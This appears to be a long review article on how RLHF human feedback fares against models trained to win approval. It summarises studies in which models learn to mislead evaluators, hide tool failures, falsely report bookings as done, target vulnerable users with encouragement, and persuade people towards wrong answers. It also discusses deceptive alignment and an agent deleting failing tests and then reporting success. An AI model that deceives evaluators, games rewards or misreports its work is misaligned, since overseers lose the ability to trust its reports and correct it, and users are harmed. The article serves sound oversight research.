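# Human feedback under pressure from much stronger adversarial AI models

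## What is human feedback for, and why might a stronger model defeat it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. A program can check a sum, for example, but it can't settle whether a summary is fair or advice is sensible. Instead, people called evaluators rate, compare or approve the outputs, and developers train the model to produce more of what the evaluators prefer.

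Human feedback relies on evaluators being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. This becomes harder when the model knows more than they do, works faster, or acts where they cannot look. The capability gap is the difference between model and evaluator in knowledge, skill or time. The problem is worse if training or the model's own aims favor outputs that win approval, whether or not they are right. In either case, the model is adversarial.

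### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already write fluent text. The developer samples two answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. Such comparisons are the standard method, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that evaluators can also supply demonstrations, numerical ratings or written critiques. In a comparison, the evaluator can also declare a tie, which *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, codes as 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss.

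People are too slow to judge every answer that training generates. The developer therefore fits a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score and stands in for the evaluators. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

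The predicted probability that an evaluator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The developer adjusts the reward model until it assigns the highest probability it can to the choices evaluators made. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this produces an estimate of people's preferences, not of the true reward, which nobody observes.

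In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards answers that scored well, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. In a 2020 experiment with text summaries, as researchers loosened that penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less.

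Errors can enter when evaluators judge the answers or when the reward model learns from those judgments. If the better answers in the data tend to be detailed or polite, the reward model may favor detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes. Better reward models and more data should reduce errors in what the reward model learns, but they won't correct the evaluators' mistakes, which even a perfect reward model would reproduce.

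### Where people still do the judging

Much current training needs no evaluator. For mathematics and code, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares the final answer with a reference or runs the code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR. According to the technical report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, its training uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and a verifier model for science questions. For tasks that nobody can verify, the developer uses a reward model trained on preference pairs.

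AI raters have also taken over part of the open-ended work. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on medical, legal and financial questions by having a language model mark each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. People did only a spot check, in which two experts reviewed 50 of the reference model's verdicts and found no errors. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) instead studies rubrics written by human experts as a training signal. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a model without any human annotation but still had people evaluate the result. These evaluators preferred its creative writing to the base model's 70.5% of the time.

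People also still compare model outputs directly. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the text used in reinforcement learning.

So human judgement is mostly still used, but at a different point in the process. Using an AI rater doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether the rater is accurate enough, and that will usually be a person when there is no reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite language-model judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

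### Adversaries, and how people go wrong

A model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever evaluators approved, so if they approve answers slightly more often when the model sounds confident or doesn't mention a failed step, it will do those things more. In a 2017 experiment, people watching through a camera judged a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping.

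A model may also mislead because someone has instructed it to. Researchers give such instructions to measure how persuasive a model of a given capability can be, since they know which answers are wrong and that the model is arguing for them. These experiments can't show whether the model would mislead without being told to.

A model may also have aims of its own and seek approval only as a means to them. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an invented optimist and an invented pessimist about AI, discusses the hypothesis of deceptive alignment, in which a model that understands its situation behaves well to keep its influence for later. The pessimist compares this to a con man who repays a $5 loan so that the lender will trust him with more. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from very capable AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research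 Institute (MIRI) adds that such a system could also hide how capable it is. An evaluator's track record is weak evidence against such a model, because the model would behave well under inspection. A model that has merely drifted repeats the tricks that training happened to reward, whereas one with its own aims could look for new tricks and hold them back. Whether present methods produce such models is in dispute, but drift alone is enough reason to worry about feedback.

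What would help a human evaluator avoid a mistake depends on its cause. An evaluator may lack expertise. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Another evaluator may have the expertise but only a few minutes to read hundreds of lines. More hours would fix that but raise the cost of evaluation. Neither training nor extra time helps an evaluator who never sees what happened. If an agent deletes the tests that failed and then reports that all tests pass, an expert who receives only the report will approve it.

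A wider capability gap plausibly makes all of these problems worse, because stronger models take on more specialised work, produce more of it per hour, and act for longer out of sight. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and Motwani and colleagues built their training method on that difference. So Yudkowsky seems to overstate the general rule when he says, in the MIRI list, that an AI must be much weaker than people in any domain where they can fully understand its actions in advance. But human feedback then depends heavily on whether judging stays easier when the model producing the answer is working against the judge.

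### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. An evaluator approves 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. She therefore approves 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers she approves are right, which most developers would be happy with.

In training, the model then learns a style of wrong answer that she approves 95% of the time. It still answers 50 questions correctly, and she still approves 45 of those answers, but she now also approves an average of 47.5 of the 50 wrong ones. Approval has risen from 50% to 92.5%, but accuracy is still 50%, and only 49% of the approved answers are right.

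Her standards haven't changed, but the wrong answers have, so her false positive rate, the share of wrong answers she approves, rose from 10% to 95%. Someone who saw only the approval figure would think the model had nearly doubled in quality. A flawless model would get only 90 approvals for its 100 right answers, so training on approval ranks the misleading model above the flawless one.

Gupta and Joshi measure this with the Youden index J, which is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the share of right answers rejected. If errors depend only on whether an answer is right, J multiplies the learning signal. Training still pushes towards correct answers when J is positive, though more slowly, and pushes away from them when J is negative. In the example, J falls from 0.8 to −0.05.

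The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but experiments with human evaluators have found that false positives increase after this kind of training.

### Do the mistakes average out?

The optimist in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* asks why biased human ratings should do more than slightly reduce a model's performance, given results showing that neural networks tolerate a lot of bad data. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports one such result. The researchers took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were then correct, compared with about 10 if all had been random. The trained network still recognised over 90% of test digits.

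Training on noisy labels works because random errors roughly cancel out, so given enough data, the network can learn from the small but consistent signal in the correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits, and the networks still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. But in these tests the wrong label depended at most on which digit the image showed, never on the individual image. They also state their key assumption that bad labels come from a random process and not from an adversary.

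Yudkowsky had already given what became the usual reply in point 20 of the MIRI list. He wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". These errors are systematic, meaning that evaluators make them predictably on certain kinds of question or answer, so asking again does not average them out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that is independent of both the question and the output, given whether the output is correct.

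If evaluators prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain right one in 75% of comparisons, the scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula converge on a lead of ln 3, about 1.1, for the wrong answer. Collecting more comparisons makes that estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. The reward model that best predicts the ratings therefore gives higher scores to what fools people, and the policy learns to produce it.

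Yudkowsky concludes that a system which perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. This conclusion needs further premises about what training does to very capable systems, and the optimist in the dialogue disputes them. The narrower claim, that a model can learn a systematic error in its feedback, is easier to test. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on decimal sums, which have known answers, and planted errors in the automatic checker. Random errors mostly just slowed learning. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and levelled off at 64.3% accuracy, by Gupta and Joshi's account, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model started writing imitation code with an arbitrary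 number as its result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse training. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format did little lasting harm because the model learned to avoid that format.

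This evidence comes from faults planted in a program. Human errors are less clear-cut, which may offer some protection. In the same experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited, and rare triggers that accompanied bad answers tended to disappear. Plesner and colleagues also provide some grounds for optimism. Their two low-cost choices of AI rater agreed only imperfectly with the reference judges, yet produced models that averaged 1 to 3 points below the best result. Very weak raters did do harm, however, and the reference judges were also language models, so the evaluation would have missed any blind spot they shared with the raters.

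The label-noise argument is therefore sound for random human error. We don't know how much of the non-random error a model can find and use, but a more capable model can presumably find more.

### What "robust" means

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger models accurately. UK AISI describes this as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For example, an AI assistant might help the evaluator, or two strong models might argue in front of her in a method called debate.

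Human feedback is robust if approval keeps tracking correctness while the model is trained to gain approval, and as the capability gap grows. An evaluator's score on a fixed set of answers doesn't establish either. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model producing them was stronger. A proper test has to count people's errors on the trained model's outputs, then repeat this with a stronger model. Evaluators can pass without being perfect, because training still favours right answers if the false positive rate stays at 10%.

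## Do people judge worse after a model is trained to win their approval?

A simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball was an early sign that people might judge worse after a model is trained to win their approval. OpenAI described it in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing a method it had developed with DeepMind. In the paper on that method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. About 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

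The evaluators were fooled because a flat picture gives little sense of depth. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to estimate.

The method already had a defence against a reward model that mispredicts its evaluators' judgments. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training, because a reward model fitted only to early clips became inaccurate once the agent's behavior changed. In the video game Pong, an agent trained on such a stale model sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to very long rallies. Fresh comparisons help with this problem, but not when the evaluators themselves are fooled, as they were by the hovering hand. The only human error the reward model allowed for was a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

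OpenAI's post gives no error counts, so it doesn't show how much worse people judged after training. Measuring that requires tasks with known answers and people who judge the model both before and after training.

### An experiment with known answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison with 150 hours of human evaluation. One task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The researchers cut each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had decided which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests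 for that problem, 34 on average.

Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 was used for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples, then trained it to maximize a reward. They compared its outputs from before and after the reward training.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments for the same task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule instead. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This rule's results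 had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 between evaluators' verdicts and actual correctness.

The evaluators had the means and the incentive to judge carefully. In the reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They all earned more for correct verdicts, and a trial round had screened out people who simply agreed with the model. None of them knew which version of the model had written an output.

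| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at reading or programming, but approval rose, and evaluators made more mistakes in all three set-ups. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct, rose by about 24 percentage points in both reading set-ups and by 18 in programming. Wen and colleagues computed this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on harder questions.

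The first row of the table shows that evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than tossing a coin. Their approval rose by only 6 points, while their errors rose by almost 16. Since the model's accuracy was nearly flat, evaluators must also have rejected more right answers, about five more in every 100 outputs. If half of the answers were right, the Youden index J, which has to be positive for feedback to push training towards correct answers, would be 0.14 before training and −0.17 after it. A developer who collected a second round of these verdicts and trained on them would then be training the model to give wrong answers. This is a calculation that the experiment did not test, because it stopped after one round.

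Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators in the two set-ups and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible people could not have produced the overall increase. With only ten programmers, the programming result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049), while both reading results were stronger evidence (p = 0.003). The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

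### What the wrong answers looked like

Before training, many wrong answers were easy to spot. The model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, or offer irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments for wrong answers mostly stuck to one side. It still invented evidence, but the evidence now fitted the claim. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. In other arguments, the model quoted the passage selectively or made an error in causal reasoning that was hard to notice in three minutes.

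After training, the model's wrong programs got past people's checks more easily. They often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on testing. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, and its clear structure made the fault easy for evaluators to find. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests but passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

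Automatic detection didn't help much either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. An earlier version had spotted bad code almost perfectly when it came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the programs from this experiment, the probe did little better than guessing. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which researchers instruct a model to mislead, because methods that work on those models may not work on one that began misleading people without being told to.

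### Is the reward to blame?

Wen and colleagues also tested whether any further training might fool people by making a model more fluent. They repeated the training with a correct reward, which they gave the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged 160 of the original 250 questions per task. This time the models did get better at the tasks. Approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before.

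So the first models could have improved, but the flawed reward trained them to do something else. The programming comparison is cleaner because its two rewards differ only in how many tests a program has to pass. When the reward counted all the tests, evaluators' confidence also matched the truth better. The reading comparison is harder to interpret. The correct reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments, which were so unconvincing that evaluators often marked "unsure". The experiment counted "unsure" as not approving, which by itself keeps false positives down. A reward that was correct about the answer but also favored persuasive arguments might have done more harm, and developers who want useful explanations will be tempted to use one like it.

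### How far the result reaches

At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, an evaluator can read only about a fifth of a 3,700-word passage in three minutes, so most had to rely on the model's argument and search for the lines it mentioned. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the training. People with an hour per question would surely have done better, since untimed readers supplied the right answers. But few developers can pay for an hour per comparison, and many Chatbot Arena users spend about a minute on one.

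The evaluators also had nobody to point out weak spots or argue the other side, and they could only approve or disapprove of a whole answer and state how confident they were. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' skill, so the results don't show how much better experts would do.

Model size matters more for the question of much stronger AI, and results from small models could understate or overstate the problem. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters didn't know more than its evaluators, and its only advantage was that they were short of time. Evaluators' judgement can therefore get much worse without any gap in knowledge, which is worrying for cases where the model does know more. On the other hand, persuasion may be an easier way than being right for a weak model to get approval when it is rewarded for it. A strong model can often get approval by being right, which leaves fewer wrong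 answers for evaluators to approve. The false positive rate could go up while the total number of approved mistakes goes down. The remaining mistakes would probably be where evaluators are least able to check, and an experiment with two small models can't show whether the overall effect would be better or worse.

### Why hiding failures pays

The evaluators in these cases never saw everything that mattered, whether because of a camera angle or a time limit. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in that situation. Their evaluator is quite rational. She sees part of what happened, considers what could have produced it, and rates the average of those possibilities. If s is what really happened, o is what she saw of it and G is the true value of an outcome, then the value that RLHF learns for s is

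G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

where B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to s′ after seeing o. Training then looks for the behavior with the highest average G_obs, which is how good things look to her, instead of the highest average G.

In one example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer and the evaluator reads only the log. Installing the graphics drivers earns 1 point. The agent can stop there or also install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages so that the log doesn't show a failure. The user dislikes hidden failures, so the agent loses 1 more point for them.

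Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When only the drivers appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped early (worth 1) and that it hid a failure (worth 1 − 6 = −5). She therefore values that log at −2.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA, logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
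| Tries CUDA, hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

An honest failure shows up in the log and scores −4. A hidden failure is really worth −5 but scores −2, because the evaluator gives the agent some benefit of the doubt. RLHF therefore selects hiding errors, which on average scores one point higher than honesty but is really worth half a point less. In this example, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that silence in the log means a hidden failure for RLHF to favor honesty.

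Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's behavior looks better than the best honest behavior because the evaluator overrates it more. They also prove that, when the same events always give the evaluator the same view, if RLHF selects behavior that isn't truly the best and would not have selected the best, the selected behavior must involve deceptive inflation or overjustification. Overjustification means doing worse work to avoid being underrated.

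Overjustification comes from the evaluator's suspicion. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and the evaluator is 90% sure that an agent that is silent about CUDA is hiding a failure. Stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4 to her, while an honest attempt is worth −2.5 and she judges it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding anything. So telling evaluators to be more suspicious can make the agent's behavior worse. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would get the average right, but a person who knew that much would have little need to give feedback.

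Lang and colleagues tested whether the learning algorithm could correct for what the evaluator can't see. They used simulated evaluators and gave the algorithm exact information about what those evaluators saw and believed. It found the best behavior in three of four cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case from the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The user values both kinds of success equally, but the comparisons reveal only their average value. The algorithm may therefore wrongly give a success with suppressed errors the higher score, which rewards the agent for suppressing them. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help with this, but giving the evaluator a better view does, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Christiano and colleagues had run into a milder version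 of the same problem. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalize large motor forces, but they dropped the penalty because people can't see forces in a video clip.

These are toy worlds with a few states, and real evaluators don't compute averages. Lang and colleagues consider their description of the evaluator optimistic. That strengthens the argument here, because a model benefits from hiding failures even when the evaluator reasons correctly.

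### Learning whom to mislead

Chatbot companies can also train on ratings from their users, which cost nothing to collect. Some users are easier than others to win good ratings from, and a model might learn to tell which ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds. Other language models played the users, so the experiment measures how training responds to flawed ratings but doesn't directly measure how often people give them.

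One of its four settings resembles the software example. A user asks the chatbot to book a trip, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. Simulated users tended to give the chatbot lower ratings when it reported the error. Within a few rounds of training, it was claiming that the booking had gone through or questioning whether the trip was a good idea.

In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, often about something harmful they were tempted to do. At first all of them rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sound advice instead, so that only a minority, who were dependent on the chatbot and easily swayed, still rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else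 appropriate advice.

This kind of failure is hard to find by sampling conversations. Someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the test scores more than the behavior. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

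The experiment made targeting easier than it would be in practice, because the background text for each vulnerable user included hints that the person was gullible or over-dependent. Real users don't come with a description like that. But real conversations do reveal a lot about people, and a more capable model should be able to pick up on weaker hints. The 2% result therefore seems more worrying than the dramatic results from settings where every user gives bad ratings.

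A milder version of the problem has reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with almost anything they said. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update included other changes, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Users noticed the flattery quickly because it was crude and affected everyone, and it would have been much harder to catch if it had affected only one user in fifty.

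### When the judgements are right and training still goes wrong

In all of these failures, evaluators approve of something they shouldn't, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes a failure in which evaluators choose correctly. Developers usually ask evaluators to compare answers from the model they are about to train, so the model has some influence over its own training data. Each comparison records which answer won but not why. If the model's better answers also contain something unwanted, evaluators will pick those answers for their quality, and the reward model will learn to reward the unwanted part as well.

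To show this, the researchers deliberately created the link. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, for prompts containing a common phrase, it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers in place of human evaluators. Between otherwise similar answers, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41% of the training pairs, the preferred answer contained "AI" and the other didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. When people ranked the answers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. RLHF on GPT-4.1's rankings raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

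A stray word is harmless, but the same procedure also worked with sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and talk of self-preservation. Hahm and colleagues tested these without retraining the model. They had it write up to 16 answers per prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, and the unwanted content became more common in all nine cases they tried. In the "AI" test, switching to an unbiased reward model from elsewhere didn't prevent this, because the answers with the unwanted content really were better. The effect disappeared only when good and bad answers were equally likely to contain the unwanted content. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust didn't fully remove the problem without making the answers worse.

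Evaluators in this set-up can pick the better answer without more time, expertise or information, but they don't see the pattern across thousands of pairs. A developer who compared winning and losing answers in bulk could find it, and Hahm and colleagues propose a detection method that looks for this split between good, biased answers and poor, unbiased ones. The experiment doesn't show that any model ties quality to content in this way without being trained to. It might happen by accident if the texts a model learned from are well written and share a slant. A model with its own aims could also do it deliberately, by giving its best work only when the answer serves those aims, and evaluators who judged every pair correctly would still reward this behaviour.

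## How far can a model that sets out to mislead people succeed?

Small models have learned to mislead their evaluators because training happened to reward it. With more capable models, researchers usually instruct the model to change people's minds, sometimes towards a false answer, and measure how often it succeeds. This is closer to the case of a strong model that has its own reasons for wanting approval. Most of the evidence concerns disputed questions, such as what the government should do. Fewer experiments use questions with known answers, though these are more relevant to human feedback.

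### Persuading people about policy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Online participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. The study measured how much further their agreement moved than that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The AI models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to persuade by providing information.

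The least skilled persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers, who earned £12 an hour and a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. To find better ones, the researchers ran a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth back, and 87 took part in the main experiment. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament. Four were world champions. The debaters picked the policies they expected to argue best, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. Tournament winners and debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations and earned £140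 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI models therefore moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who started out opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader, depending on the group. Forty-three human debaters came back for eight hours of practice in which they could chat with the AI and see what it would have written at any stage of their old conversations. Their effect rose by only 1 point afterward, which could be chance.

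The AI also had an advantage when money was involved. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

### More claims, whether or not they are true

The AI's lead seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so a participant facing 37 claims had roughly 23 seconds per claim to read, check and reply.

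Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims statistically accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-check found inaccurate.

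This last result is the most worrying for human feedback, although nobody had asked participants to look for false claims, and an evaluator whose job is to find errors should do better. It's also unclear why volume works, because the restriction reduced length, speed and number of claims together. People may have been persuaded by the amount of evidence, or they may have had too little time to think of objections.

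When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring for politics, but it doesn't protect human feedback, because an evaluator gives her verdict within minutes of reading the answer, and the model trains on that verdict even if she later changes her mind.

### Does manipulation work better than information?

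Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people instead of informing them. Their paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason or weakens it. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

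In each experiment, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to put more money into a risky fund. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics with about a third of participants. With another third, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The remaining participants read cards that were also one-sided, with no AI involved. The researchers then measured whether people's existing beliefs had strengthened or reversed, and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

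Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency, in the policy conversations only. The counts measure how often the tactics appeared, not how well they worked. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's responses when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal.

On policy, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of the four measures, but neither beat the other, so the extra tactics didn't change more minds. In finance, the instructions to manipulate strengthened existing beliefs in more people but made no significant difference to the other measures. In health, the instructions reversed more beliefs, while the version without them strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. So manipulation and changes of mind went together only some of the time.

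The same was true of individual tactics. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned other people. These correlations are weak evidence, because the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. A model might also appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make the tactic look less effective than it is.

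This suggests that evaluators who watch for manipulative language would miss much of what changes people's minds, since a misleading answer can be calm and full of facts. The results differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer who finds that evaluators in one country are hard to sway shouldn't assume the same of evaluators elsewhere.

### When one answer is right

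People can change their minds without making a mistake. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguished persuasion from error with a game about policy proposals. They assigned each participant a set of values and offered a $1 bonus for choosing whichever of three proposals best fitted those values. The participant knew only some of the proposals' effects, while the persuader knew all of them and argued for a proposal that wasn't the best fit.

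OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 51% of these games, and 66% when it could also see what the participant knew and valued. Human persuaders won 34% and 35% in the same two conditions. Yet participants almost never chose worse than a perfectly rational program would have with the same information. They reasoned well, but from facts the persuader had selected. Their bonuses averaged only 9 cents, which suggests that they rarely found the best proposal. An evaluator who reads an incomplete software log has the same problem, because careful reasoning can't supply what the model left out.

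These participants were also more careful than most, because the researchers dropped the half of completed games in which the participant's first choice, made before any message arrived, did not fit the assigned values. Less careful people might have made errors of reasoning as well.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to what evaluators do. Participants earned money for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most chatted during the quiz with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers warned them that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer, and they paid human partners for succeeding.

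Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for in 88.6% of cases when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. The figures for human partners were 85.1% and 35.4%. Some quiz takers would have got those questions wrong anyway, but Claude's misleading advice lowered accuracy below that of people who took the quiz alone.

If going along with Claude counts as approving its answer, quiz takers approved 45.7% of wrong answers and rejected 11.4% of right ones. The Youden index, which is the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, is therefore 0.43, compared with 0.50 for human partners. Training on these verdicts would still push a model towards right answers, but less than half as strongly as perfect feedback would.

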